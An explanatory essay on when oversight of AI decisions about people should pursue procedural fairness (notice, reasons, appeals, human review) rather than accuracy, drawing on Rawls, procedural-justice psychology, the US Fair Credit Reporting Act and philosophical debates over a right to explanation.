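# When AI oversight should aim at procedural fairness instead of better outcomes

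## What is procedural fairness, and how does it differ from accuracy?

Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone makes a decision, whatever the outcome. Lawyers call much of it due process in the United States and natural justice in many other common-law countries. It usually means telling people that a decision is coming, hearing their side, giving reasons and letting them challenge the result. Accuracy is how often decisions match the correct answer, where one exists. A court can follow a fair procedure and still convict an innocent person, and deciding cases by coin toss would sometimes produce the correct verdict even though the procedure is unfair.

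The distinction now matters in practice because organisations hand many decisions about people to AI systems. Some rules for these systems aim at better decisions. Others give people notice, reasons, a human decision-maker or a second look, without trying to improve the decisions themselves. Hiring is a good example. According to surveys cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), the share of US organisations using AI for personnel tasks rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, and in many cases software rejects an application before any person reads it.

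### One rejection, four complaints

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a call centre. Software scores her application, and an hour later she receives a rejection, though nobody at the company has read what she sent. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and she might make any of four complaints: that she was qualified, so the decision was wrong; that the software rejects people her age more often than younger people; that nobody told her why she was rejected; or that nobody would look at her application again.

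All four come out in conversation as "that's unfair", but they call for different evidence and different repairs.

The claim that the company got it wrong is about accuracy. Testing it requires defining "qualified" and counting mistakes. In a survey of job seekers, Wang and colleagues described each hiring system as wrongly rejecting 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Applicants fear this mistake, and in a survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, 88% agreed that screening loses qualified candidates whose CVs do not match the job description exactly. An employer could avoid wrongful rejections by rejecting nobody, though, so it will also count the unqualified people the software lets through.

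Performance is how well a system achieves its purpose. It includes accuracy, but also speed, cost and harm avoided. Software that makes as many mistakes as the company's recruiters but screens ten thousand applications overnight performs better without being more accurate.

Her complaint about age concerns group fairness, which is whether a system's results, or its mistakes, fall evenly across groups. The evidence for it is statistical, so a single rejection cannot prove or refute it. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk at nearly twice the rate of White ones. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) asks what would be left to object to if ProPublica had found no such gap. There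 would still be much to object to. For example, a defendant may be unable to understand or challenge the score. Group fairness compares people with one another, whereas procedural fairness concerns what the decision-maker owes to each of them, so a company that treats everyone equally badly can meet the first standard and fail the second.

A tool can also be fair between groups without being accurate. One that picked applicants at random would favour no group, but it would be useless for finding good employees. Narayanan points out that vendors of real hiring tools advertise the bias audits their products have passed, but to Narayanan's knowledge, none has let outsiders check whether the tools predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview product, Retorio, the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the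 candidate's face.

Her remaining complaints, that the company gave no reason and refused to look again, are about procedure. If the company later proved that she lacked a certificate the job requires, it would disprove her claim that the decision was wrong. That proof would not clearly defeat her claim that the company owed her an explanation, though philosophers dispute whether this second claim has moral weight of its own.

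Legitimacy is easy to confuse with perceived legitimacy. Legitimacy is the right to decide, which gives people reason to accept a decision even when they lose. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has that right. Surveys can measure this belief, but it can be mistaken. If the call centre sent the applicant a warm letter with an invented reason, she might well think better of the process, and she would be wrong to. Still, such beliefs depend on more than who won. In *Organizational Justice*, a review of research on fairness at work, Colquitt cites hundreds of studies in which people's sense of fairness was distinct from their satisfaction with the outcome.

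### Cakes, trials and bets

Accuracy and fair procedure can conflict only in some kinds of decisions. The standard classification, from the political philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), is based on whether there is a standard for the right outcome that does not depend on the procedure, and whether some procedure is sure to meet it.

Rawls speaks of perfect procedural justice when there is an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that is sure to produce that outcome. For example, suppose several people want to divide a cake equally, and one of them cuts it and takes the last piece. The cutter wants as much cake as possible, so they cut equal slices. Rawls thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, when much is at stake.

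A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It has a clear standard, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. But no rules of evidence guarantee that result, so a court can follow the law carefully and still send an innocent person to prison.

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people voluntarily make a series of bets, nobody cheats and the odds favour no one, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is, because fair bets produced it. Rawls adds that the players must actually make the bets, so nobody may take another person's money on the ground that a fair game could have had the same result.

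Most AI decisions about people resemble the trial in that there is a correct answer, but no system always reaches it. A claimant either meets the conditions for a benefit or does not, and a taxpayer either committed fraud or did not. A borrower will either repay or not, although nobody can know which on the day of the loan.

Hiring is a mixed case, because there is a correct answer about whether an applicant holds a required licence, but there may be none about which of forty capable applicants should get the single post. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter on the philosophy of fair AI, makes the related point that designers who automate hiring must define a "good employee", and that the definition reflects the values of whoever writes it. When no agreed standard can settle the choice, hiring becomes more like the fair bet, and a lottery among the capable applicants starts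 to look defensible.

The type of case determines which objections are good ones. With the cake, nobody has to choose between a fair procedure and the right result. With the bets, there is no accuracy to improve, so people can object only to the procedure. With the trial, and therefore with most AI decisions, one can always ask whether a different procedure would make fewer mistakes. Anyone who defends hearings and human judgment in these cases must consider that they may make decisions worse.

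The classification also helps assess the call centre's most likely reply, that a careful recruiter would have rejected her too. If hiring were like betting, this reply would have no force, just as bets that were never placed justify no outcome. If hiring is like a trial, the reply has some force because it suggests that the result was correct, but it leaves open whether the company treated her properly in reaching that result. Rawls thought that trials have purposes besides finding the truth, and that their rules should serve the search for truth in a way "consistent with the other ends of the law".

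### Why people care about procedure

The psychological research began in the early 1970s with John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. They distinguished two kinds of control that people may have over a dispute: decision control, which is power over the outcome, and process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments that the decider hears. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the next three decades of work, shows how much of each people have under familiar procedures. People who bargain keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control but can still refuse the deal. In an adversarial trial, they give up decision control but still present their own case. Before an inquisitor, who both investigates and decides, they give up both. An applicant whom software scores on a fixed form has roughly as little control as someone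 before an inquisitor.

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of resolving them, leaving words such as "lawyer" and "judge" out of the descriptions. A strong majority picked the adversarial procedure as the fairest. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries whose courts are inquisitorial, so familiarity does not seem to explain it. Thibaut and Walker gave an instrumental explanation in their 1975 book. According to Bobocel and Gosse's summary in *Procedural Justice*, a history of the field, they argued that people want process control because it gives them indirect control over the outcome. On this view, a woman who can put her own case has a better chance of getting the job she deserves.

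MacCoun reports another finding from the same programme, that the adversarial format gave the decider facts that were less representative of all those available than an inquisitor's own investigation did. So the procedure that people thought fairest was not clearly the better one for finding out what happened. By 1978 Thibaut and Walker were recommending inquisitorial methods for disputes about truth and adversarial ones for conflicts of interest, though MacCoun doubts that anyone can maintain this division in practice.

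Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, both social psychologists, thought that self-interest could not account for everything researchers had found. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), they proposed the group-value model. In this model, people draw part of their sense of worth from belonging to groups, and they take the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing. An official who listens and explains shows a person that they count, so a hearing is worth having even when it cannot change the result. Lind and Tyler expected self-interest to matter too, with procedure having more influence on what people think of an institution over the long run and the outcome having more influence on how satisfied they are with one decision.

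The two explanations make different predictions about people who are heard only after a decision has been made. If people value speaking only because it may sway the decision, they should not value speaking afterwards. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 with 179 undergraduates, who had to work towards a goal that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke.

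That ordering partly supports both camps. Speaking too late to influence the decision still raised fairness ratings, which Thibaut and Walker's account does not predict, but speaking in time raised them more, as the account predicts. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of speaking. A goal set in a laboratory matters much less than a livelihood, and the students gave up nothing by rating a procedure as fair. Wang and colleagues later adapted the logic of the test to AI hiring and found that job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many.

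Evidence also comes from people with real money at stake. In the 1980s New Jersey began sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to quick, informal, non-binding arbitration. Officials expected this to relieve the courts, but MacCoun and colleagues found that cases took longer to finish. Litigants who would otherwise have settled privately chose the hearing, and private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%. When researchers asked why, people on both sides most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning and saving money.

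A later study by Lind and others pooled federal arbitration cases from nine states. The perceived fairness of the procedure was a stronger predictor of whether litigants accepted the award than the size of the award was (standardised path coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). This is a correlation, and people who already mean to accept an award may remember the hearing as fairer than they otherwise would. But accepting an award has consequences, so it is better evidence than a questionnaire answer.

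### Where accuracy belongs to procedure

So far accuracy and procedure have looked like separate things. They are not wholly separate. In 1980 the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal listed six criteria by which, he thought, people judge a procedure:

- consistency: it applies in the same way to different people and at different times;
- bias suppression: it keeps out the decider's self-interest and fixed ideas;
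- accuracy: it rests on as much good information and informed opinion as possible;
- correctability: it offers ways to change or reverse a wrong decision;
- representativeness: it reflects the concerns of everyone whom the decision affects;
- ethicality: it fits the moral standards that people hold.

Leventhal's list, which includes accuracy, was mostly speculative, but later studies have supported it. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* drew on telephone interviews in 1984 with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things independently shaped whether they thought the authorities had acted fairly: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, their freedom from bias, the chance they gave people to state their case, the quality of the decision, and the opportunity to correct errors. Ordinary people, then, count getting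 the decision right as part of a fair procedure. But the residents were rating their own impressions of the decision's quality, which can be wrong.

The criteria also conflict with one another. Software is very good at consistency. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an automated system for speeding fines, which fines politicians like anyone else but also makes no allowance for a driver rushing to a sick relative in hospital. Tyler describes the same conflict in criminal sentencing, where judges can fit the punishment to the offender only if they are free to give different sentences for the same crime.

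One way to separate procedural fairness from accuracy is to compare systems that are equally accurate. If two hiring systems each reject 20% of qualified applicants, but only one gives reasons, the difference between them is procedural. Appeals are harder to classify because a good appeal process corrects mistakes, which raises accuracy, but it may also matter to people who lose their appeals. Much of the disagreement about AI oversight is over how much of an appeal's value comes from each effect.

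### The six safeguards

A safeguard is a procedural feature that a lawmaker or company adds to an automated decision. Six safeguards come up often. Researchers on workplace justice, such as Colquitt, often classify explanations separately as "informational justice". For AI decisions, it makes more sense to count them as procedure, since a letter of explanation may be an applicant's only contact with the company.

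| Safeguard | What it is | What it lets a decision subject do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement that an AI system takes part in the decision | Know about the system, and prepare, object or go elsewhere |
| Explanation | Meaningful reasons for the decision | Understand the result and spot a mistake, but not reverse it |
| Human involvement | A person makes, or can change, the decision that the system recommends | Have a person answer for the result, without having to ask |
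| Opt-out | A right to ask for a human decision from the start | Avoid the automated decision |
| Appeal | A right to a fresh look after the decision | Contest a rejection and perhaps overturn it |
| Bias audit | An independent check of results across groups | Nothing in their own case |

The call-centre applicant could use the opt-out or the appeal to seek a human decision herself. A bias audit might show that she was right about age, and the company might fix the software for next year's applicants, but nobody would reopen her file. Narayanan observes that campaigners have found it much harder to get organisations to provide appeals and other individual protections than to get them to fix statistical disparities. One reason is that appeals need staff, and saving on staff costs is a large part of why organisations automate.

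Human involvement needs the most careful reading of the six because Wang and colleagues use the term for two different arrangements. In one, the AI system makes suggestions and a person decides every case. In the other, the system screens applicants first and a person decides among those who pass. A company with the second arrangement can truthfully say that a human makes its hiring decisions, even though no human considered the woman whom the software rejected within the hour.

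## Did credit reporting law win acceptance without making reports more accurate?

The best-known precedent for governing AI through procedure is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It gave people the right to see and dispute the files that credit bureaus keep on them, but did not regulate the formulas that turn those files into lending decisions. Andrews (2026) argues in *The 1970 Law That Solves AI's Legitimacy Crisis* that this made the industry legitimate and let it grow, and that AI law should take the same approach. If so, procedural safeguards can win acceptance for a system whose calculations nobody has inspected or improved. But the history is a poor test of this idea because the Act also required bureaus to be accurate, and nobody seems to have measured accuracy or public trust before it passed.

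### Credit bureaus before the Act

A credit bureau collects records of how people repay their debts and sells them to lenders. By the late 1960s American bureaus held files on more than 110 million people, and in 1967 they issued over 97 million reports, according to a Senate report cited in *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 1971 article in the *Duke Law Journal*. Many bureaus served one town and one kind of lender. *An Overview and History of Credit Reporting* (Furletti, 2002) describes how bureaus searched local newspapers for arrests, promotions, marriages and deaths, and added the clippings to people's files. Investigators also interviewed neighbours. They recorded people's drinking habits and sexual orientation, and some made up damaging information, according to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a history by the privacy group EPIC.

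People had little chance of finding out about their credit reports. Some bureaus discouraged lenders from telling applicants that a report existed (Hunt, 2005, *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America*). Strangers could get the reports more easily. For a programme broadcast in 1969, CBS News invented a company, rented a mailbox and asked twenty bureaus for reports on people picked at random from telephone books. Ten bureaus sent the reports without asking any questions. The programme combined scenes from this test with an interview in which the head of the bureaus' trade association said that only legitimate lenders could get reports.

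Suing over a false report was rarely worthwhile. In every state that had considered the matter except Georgia and Idaho, a person harmed by the report could win a defamation case only by proving that the bureau had acted with malice.

### What a refused borrower can do

Suppose a bank refuses a man a car loan because his credit report lists an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with a similar name. Lenders report accounts, and the bureau has to work out whose they are, so such mix-ups happen. One study from the 1980s, which Hunt cites, found them in a little over 10% of reports. Under the Act as it took effect in 1971, the man could proceed as follows:

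1. The bank had to tell him that a credit report had counted against him, and give him the bureau's name and address.
2. He could ask the bureau what was in his file. It had to disclose the substance of everything except medical information, say where most of it came from, and name those who had recently received reports on him.
3. If he disputed the debt, the bureau had to investigate, unless it had reasonable grounds to think his complaint frivolous.
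4. If the debt was not his, or the bureau could not verify that it was, the bureau had to delete it and, if he asked, tell recent recipients.
5. If the bureau stood by the entry, he could write a short statement of his side, which the bureau had to include in later reports.

Congress has since made some of these steps easier. Bureaus now have a deadline for investigating, and people can get a free report every year. A refused applicant can get another free report by asking within 60 days (Lux, Mistry and Zoltak, 2025, *Addressing the Challenges of Credit Reporting*). The man would now dispute the debt with both the bureau and the company that reported it.

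The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and its implementing regulation requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it scored. In *The Scored Society*, the law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014) found few lawsuits under the Act, which they attributed to the cost of suing for such small sums.

So the man gets notice, an explanation and a kind of appeal, but he can appeal only an entry in his file. Neither law requires the bank to reconsider his application or gives him a right to have a person decide it. He also cannot contest the formula used to score him. Since 2003 he has been able to learn his credit score, which sums up his file, and up to four "key factors" behind it, but the law does not require anyone to tell him how much each factor mattered. Citron and Pasquale point out that a borrower whose payment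 is sixty days late cannot find out whether paying it will raise her score.

### Andrews's argument

Andrews thinks Congress was right to stay out of the formulas and says it "regulated responsibility, not calculations". Congress defined the industry's terms and gave people the means to find and challenge mistakes. A bureau that ignored their disputes could face a lawsuit, so it had to know where its data came from and be able to correct them. Officials did not need to understand how anyone computed a score. Andrews adds that firms which had warned that the Act would destroy them became multinationals because the Act forced them "to earn public legitimacy". A similar AI law would hold companies responsible for what their systems produce. They would have to trace and correct the errors that people report, and could not excuse themselves by saying that the model was too complex to explain.

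Economics supports part of this. Hunt observes that a lender usually loses more by lending to someone who defaults than by turning away someone who would have repaid. Lenders and bureaus therefore have less reason to remove false unfavorable entries than to find missing true ones. Borrowers have the opposite incentive, and they know whether a debt is real. A right to dispute entries uses that knowledge without requiring an inspector to check anything.

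On this reasoning, though, the procedure is valuable because it makes reports more accurate. Andrews does not explicitly make the separate claim that people will accept inaccurate reports if the procedure is fair, and lists accuracy standards among the Act's achievements.

### The duty to be accurate

The Act requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so it is not a purely procedural law. Congress wanted accurate reports, but it set no limit on bureaus' error rate and had them judged by how they worked. Hunt explains that a false report does not in itself break the law. A bureau is in breach if it fails to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would take, and courts have weighed the cost of further accuracy against its benefits. In 1971 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforced the Act, said they would look at, among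 other things, staff training, the reliability of sources and whether a bureau confirmed damaging information with a second source.

The right to dispute entries can also make a file less accurate. Hunt cites an analysis of disputes from 2002 in which the companies that had supplied the data admitted that about 10% of the disputed items were wrong. Bureaus deleted another 16% because nobody had finished investigating before the legal deadline, and some of those items may well have been true. Credit repair companies, which charge people to clean up their files, exploit this by disputing true entries to get them deleted. According to one estimate given to Congress in 2003, they were responsible for about a third of all disputes. Few people dispute mistakes in their own favour. Disputes therefore tend to make borrowers look more creditworthy, but don't necessarily make files better at predicting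 who will repay.

Few refused borrowers seem to use the right. In the early 1990s the bureaus' trade association released figures on nearly 16,000 people whom lenders had turned down. The figures imply that only about one in fifteen asked for their report. A quarter of those disputed something in it, and about 14% of the disputed reports, 36 in all, changed enough to reverse the lender's decision. The procedure helped those who went through with it considerably, but it could not have removed most of the errors from the system. The association never published the full study, so outsiders could not check how it chose its sample.

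### How accurate are the reports now?

The best evidence comes from a study that Congress ordered and the FTC reported in 2012. Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the researchers recruited 1,001 consumers and had trained staff help them check 2,968 reports from the three national bureaus for mistakes that could affect their credit. The researchers encouraged anyone who found a mistake to use the Act's dispute process, then obtained new reports and scores to see what had changed.

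| Result | Share of the 1,001 consumers |
|---|---|
| Disputed a potentially important error in at least one report | 26% |
| Had a report changed after the dispute | 21% |
| Had their credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category | 5% |

The last row matters most to a borrower, because one person in twenty had an error serious enough that they would probably have paid more for a car loan or a mortgage. According to the FTC, correction changed the score by more than 100 points for only one person in 250.

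These figures could be too high, because the researchers treated any change after a dispute as a confirmed error, although bureaus also delete true entries that they cannot verify. They could also be too low, because participants had little reason to report mistakes that helped them. Either way, many reports still contained errors four decades after the Act. There is no comparable figure for 1970, so the study cannot show whether the Act reduced errors. They may have been much more common when bureaus relied on newspaper clippings.

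In 2015 the FTC published a follow-up on 121 participants whose disputes had not been resolved in their favour. It is the closest test in the record of whether people accept the outcome when they lose. Thirty-seven of them (31%) now agreed that the information was correct. The other 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong, but half of them planned to drop the matter anyway. Giving up a dispute is therefore weak evidence that someone accepts the result. The 84 may have been mistaken about their files. The survey also had no comparison group of people without a right to dispute, so it cannot show whether having that right made people more accepting.

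### Complaints and recent rule changes

Complaints have risen sharply since then. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now shares enforcement of the Act with the FTC. It received 1.6 million complaints about financial companies in 2023, nearly 3.2 million in 2024 and more than 6.6 million in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints, or 88%, concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026).

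The fourfold rise in complaints does not show that errors rose fourfold. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for much of the increase. The agency has also called the system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". Some people now use chatbots to write their complaints, which makes complaining easier. Yet the companies confirmed a commercial relationship with the named consumer in about 5.4 million cases, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). This suggests that most complaints were about real people, but they may still be invalid, since credit repair firms also act for real customers.

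The agency has responded mainly by changing how people complain. In 2026 it added steps to the filing process (Gerstner, *The CFPB Has New Rules for You to Make Complaints*, 2026). ProPublica (2026) reported in September that the agency would stop publishing complaints in consumers' own words. The agency has also proposed making its complaint-handling team 40% smaller than it was at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026). Consumer advocates object most to the agency steering people to the credit bureaus first. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by Americans for Financial Reform, calls this an apparent "effort to stifle complaints" and says people have a right to choose where to complain.

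In May 2025 the CFPB also withdrew a proposal to treat many data brokers, which sell personal information, as credit bureaus under the Act. In August it proposed raising the threshold above which it supervises credit reporting firms, then $7 million in annual receipts. None of these changes repeals the borrower's right to dispute an entry, but they make complaint totals an even worse measure of accuracy, because a fall in 2027 could simply mean that complaining had become harder.

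### Did the Act make the industry grow?

The industry grew after 1970. Hunt calculates that its revenue quintupled in real terms between 1972 and the early 2000s, twice the growth of the economy as a whole. But the industry had already been growing for decades before Congress regulated it. The trade association had fewer than 100 member bureaus in 1916, 800 in 1927 and about twice as many by 1955.

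Credit reporting was also changing for other reasons around the time the law passed. Banks began issuing credit cards on a large scale in the late 1960s. In 1968 retailers held nearly six times as much revolving credit as banks, and by 1978 the two were roughly level. Banks wanted to lend across whole regions, so they needed files that no local bureau had. Computers made such files possible, and Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco had automated bureaus by 1967, three years before the Act. Small bureaus that could not afford computers sold out to larger ones. By the early 2000s the industry was issuing ten times as many reports as thirty years earlier with about the same number of staff. A right to dispute entries seems unlikely to have caused that change.

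Growth is also a poor measure of public acceptance. Lenders and other businesses buy credit reports, and the people described in them cannot switch to a competitor. Borrowers who thought the system illegitimate would still have needed loans. Hunt cites an estimate that scoring applicants with bureau data cuts late payment by 20–30% compared with relying on a loan officer's judgment, so the industry may have succeeded because it helped lenders make better predictions.

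The little evidence on public opinion does not suggest that the Act won acceptance for credit reporting. In 2005 Hunt wrote that the industry still had "a poor reputation in the eyes of many consumers". Congress held more hearings on the industry in the late 1980s, the early 1990s and 2003, and strengthened the law in 1996 and 2003. People might have been even angrier without the Act, but there seem to be no surveys of trust from before and after 1970 that could show this.

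The strongest evidence in Andrews's favour is Furletti's report that, after the Act passed, the bureaus stopped reporting marriages, promotions and arrests and concentrated on credit information that they could verify. Furletti's account draws on a workshop led by executives of TransUnion, one of the three national bureaus, who had an interest in saying the industry had reformed, and Hunt still listed arrests in 2005 as something a report might contain. Even so, removing gossip from a file is a real improvement. It makes the file more relevant and reliable as well as improving procedure, so it cannot show that procedure alone won people over.

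The bureaus may also have benefited from legal protection. Under the Act, a person who learns what is in a report through the Act's disclosure process cannot sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence, unless the bureau supplied false information with malice or intent to injure. Citron and Pasquale call this "a major concession" to the industry and argue that it encouraged bureaus to stall. The concession was probably smaller than it sounds, because almost every state that had ruled on the question already required proof of malice. The Duke article adds that the Act let people sue over unreasonable procedures, which are easier to prove than malice. Still, limits on liability are another possible reason for the industry's growth, unrelated to public acceptance.

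No study appears to isolate the Act's effect on accuracy, trust or growth. Such a study would be hard to do because the law applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The Cato Institute's *Reputation under Regulation*, which is critical of the Act, similarly says that nobody can know how credit reporting would have developed if courts had shaped it through the lawsuits that the Act displaced.

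### Facts and scores

Even if Andrews is right about credit reporting, the lesson may not apply to AI. Andrews writes that people can identify errors in an AI system's output even when the system is opaque. This is plausible when the system gets a fact wrong. The man refused a car loan knows that the debt is not his, and a job applicant knows that she holds a licence the software overlooked.

A score is harder to dispute. Citron and Pasquale cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three bureaus. They see this as a sign that the scores are arbitrary. Hunt offers a more innocent explanation, that the bureaus receive data at different times and process them differently. A borrower with three different scores can't tell which is right, and may find that every entry in all three files is true. Someone rejected because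 of an AI system's prediction is in much the same position. For that reason, Citron and Pasquale want the FTC to have full access to scoring systems to test them, which would regulate the calculations as well as the responsibility for them.

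## Why should a fair procedure matter if the decision stays the same?

Credit reporting law combines fair procedure with a duty to be accurate. A thought experiment can separate the two. Suppose two benefit offices use the same software and reach the same decision on every claim. One office gives reasons for each refusal and hears the claimant's objections. The other sends only the result. If the hearings never change a decision, does the second office wrong the people it refuses?

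Many people feel that a fair procedure matters even if the decision stays the same, and psychologists have found that people value having their say when it is too late to affect the result. But this feeling could be mistaken, and hearings cost money that could go to claimants. Lawyers and philosophers have defended the feeling by appealing to respect, people's need to plan, the authority of those in power, and disagreement about what a good decision is. With each defence, they have to answer people who think that only results count.

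### Accuracy at a price

Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist at Harvard, treats accuracy as something that society buys. In *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994), Kaplow argued that more careful procedures cost money, so they are worth having only when their benefits exceed their cost. In a simple version of the calculation, a hearing lowers the chance of a wrong decision from p to q, a wrong decision does harm worth H on average, and the hearing costs c. The hearing is worth holding if

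(p − q) × H > c

Suppose a wrong decision does $5,000 of harm and a hearing costs $200. A hearing that cuts the error rate from 10% to 4% prevents $300 of expected harm per claim, which is more than it costs. If it cuts the rate only to 8%, it prevents $100, which is less than it costs. In the two benefit offices, the hearings change no decisions, so the error rate stays the same and any cost is too high by this calculation.

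Kaplow also values accuracy only for its effects. Much of its benefit comes from how people behave when they expect courts to get things right. For example, people have more reason to obey the law if courts can tell the guilty from the innocent. Measuring the exact harm from an accident does less good, because drivers could not have foreseen it when they decided how carefully to drive. So someone who values accuracy for its effects will sometimes accept more mistakes to save money.

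This view can also count people's liking for hearings. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), Kaplow and the economist Steven Shavell treated a taste for fair treatment as part of well-being, so an official could add the value that claimants place on a hearing to the left side of the calculation. They objected only to giving fairness weight beyond its effects on well-being, which they argued would sometimes lead a society to choose a policy that left everyone worse off.

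Anyone who disagrees has to say what a hearing provides besides better decisions and more satisfied people. One clue is that a fake hearing could satisfy people just as well. Suppose the second office set up a chatbot that listened sympathetically and then deleted everything claimants told it. Their satisfaction would count in the chatbot's favour until they found out, but many people would say the office had wronged them from the start.

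### Respect

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law at Yale, tried to explain what that wrong is. Administrative law has to justify letting officials use their own judgment in matters that affect other people's lives. In the 1970s Mashaw criticised the US Supreme Court's balancing test for hearings, which resembles Kaplow's calculation, for taking too narrow a view of what people value. In 1981 Mashaw explored a "dignitary" theory, which also considers what a procedure does to the self-respect of the people who go through it. The core of the argument is roughly this:

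1. People can understand reasons and answer them.
2. An official who decides something important about a person, without giving reasons or hearing a reply, treats that ability as if it did not matter.
3. This is disrespectful even when the decision is correct.
4. So the official owes the person reasons and a hearing, whatever the result.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness and machine learning, applies a similar idea to private companies. A coach who picked a running team by shoe colour could apply that rule with perfect consistency, but the choice would still be arbitrary. People would not tolerate an employer who chose staff this way, even if rejected applicants could try elsewhere. According to the chapter, serious decisions need good reasons out of respect for the people they affect. The example doesn't separate respect from outcomes, though,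 because choosing by shoe colour would also put slow runners on the team.

Mashaw questioned this approach. People who want a better result often complain about the procedure, and may have done so for so long that they can no longer tell the two complaints apart. Even if the concern for dignity is real, it is hard to say how much procedure it requires, because a claimant could call the refusal of a second hearing an insult, and then the refusal of a third. Money spent on hearings also can't be spent on preventing mistakes, and being wrongly refused payment after a polite hearing seems worse than being correctly paid without one.

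These objections limit the argument from respect but don't refute it. The argument is fairly strong for notice and explanations, since giving a claimant a short, honest reason takes little effort, and weaker for a full hearing in every case. Respect also requires that the official holding a hearing be willing to change the decision, even if no claimant ever gives her cause to. If the office has settled in advance that nothing a claimant says can matter, its hearing is not much better than the chatbot.

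### Planning and self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers a more practical argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She describes IMPACT, a complex, secret model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people with a measure it could not explain.

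On Vredenburgh's account, the teachers had lost the power of "informed self-advocacy". This covers being able to tell decision-makers what the rules should be, to adjust one's behaviour to the rules, and to challenge mistakes and unfairness. The argument for a right to explanation is as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy when they cannot avoid an institution and others in it hold power over them.
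2. Secret or very complex decisions threaten this interest, and only explanations can protect it adequately.
3. Decision-makers can provide good enough explanations at a tolerable cost.
4. So people have a right to them.

Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state the rule in general terms, say why it is appropriate, and tell people what usually helps someone satisfy it. The explanation need not describe the software's code. A general explanation can be enough for people to fix mistakes. Robodebt, an Australian system for recovering welfare debts, assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. It therefore credited seasonal workers with income in periods when they had earned little or nothing, and demanded money back. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debts without knowing how the software had handled their own file.

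Evidence is less useful without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they could not judge from the score alone whether the test was a fair way to choose staff.

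Someone who cares only about outcomes can accept much of this argument, because an explanation can improve later outcomes. It can help a claimant meet the conditions next time or help a campaign change a bad rule, and those benefits belong in Kaplow's calculation. The argument therefore shows that procedure has consequences beyond the decision at hand. It gives weaker support to the claim that procedure matters apart from its consequences, though calling explanation a right does stop an office from withholding it whenever that would be slightly cheaper.

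The most serious objection is that having to explain decisions can make them worse. Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. They find that these requirements conflict with making accurate decisions in open-ended cases, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way. For example, an editor may correctly see promise in a young writer without being able to say what it consists of. If she had to give reasons an outsider could check, she might rely on degrees and prizes instead, and choose worse. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, although legality, fairness or trust may require them in particular cases.

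Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that the most popular versions of this right are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what their supporters want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right.

Vredenburgh replies that the duty to explain should vary with the stakes and with what the institution is deciding. When an institution imposes harms or decides entitlements, as in criminal punishment or welfare, the right to explanation rules out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. When it distributes benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, more abstract explanations are enough. People should also have free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices citing a "failure to cooperate"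 but no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

This answers the objection well for benefits, because the law usually states the criteria in advance and an office loses little accuracy by repeating them. The answer is weaker for hiring, where the criteria are often open-ended.

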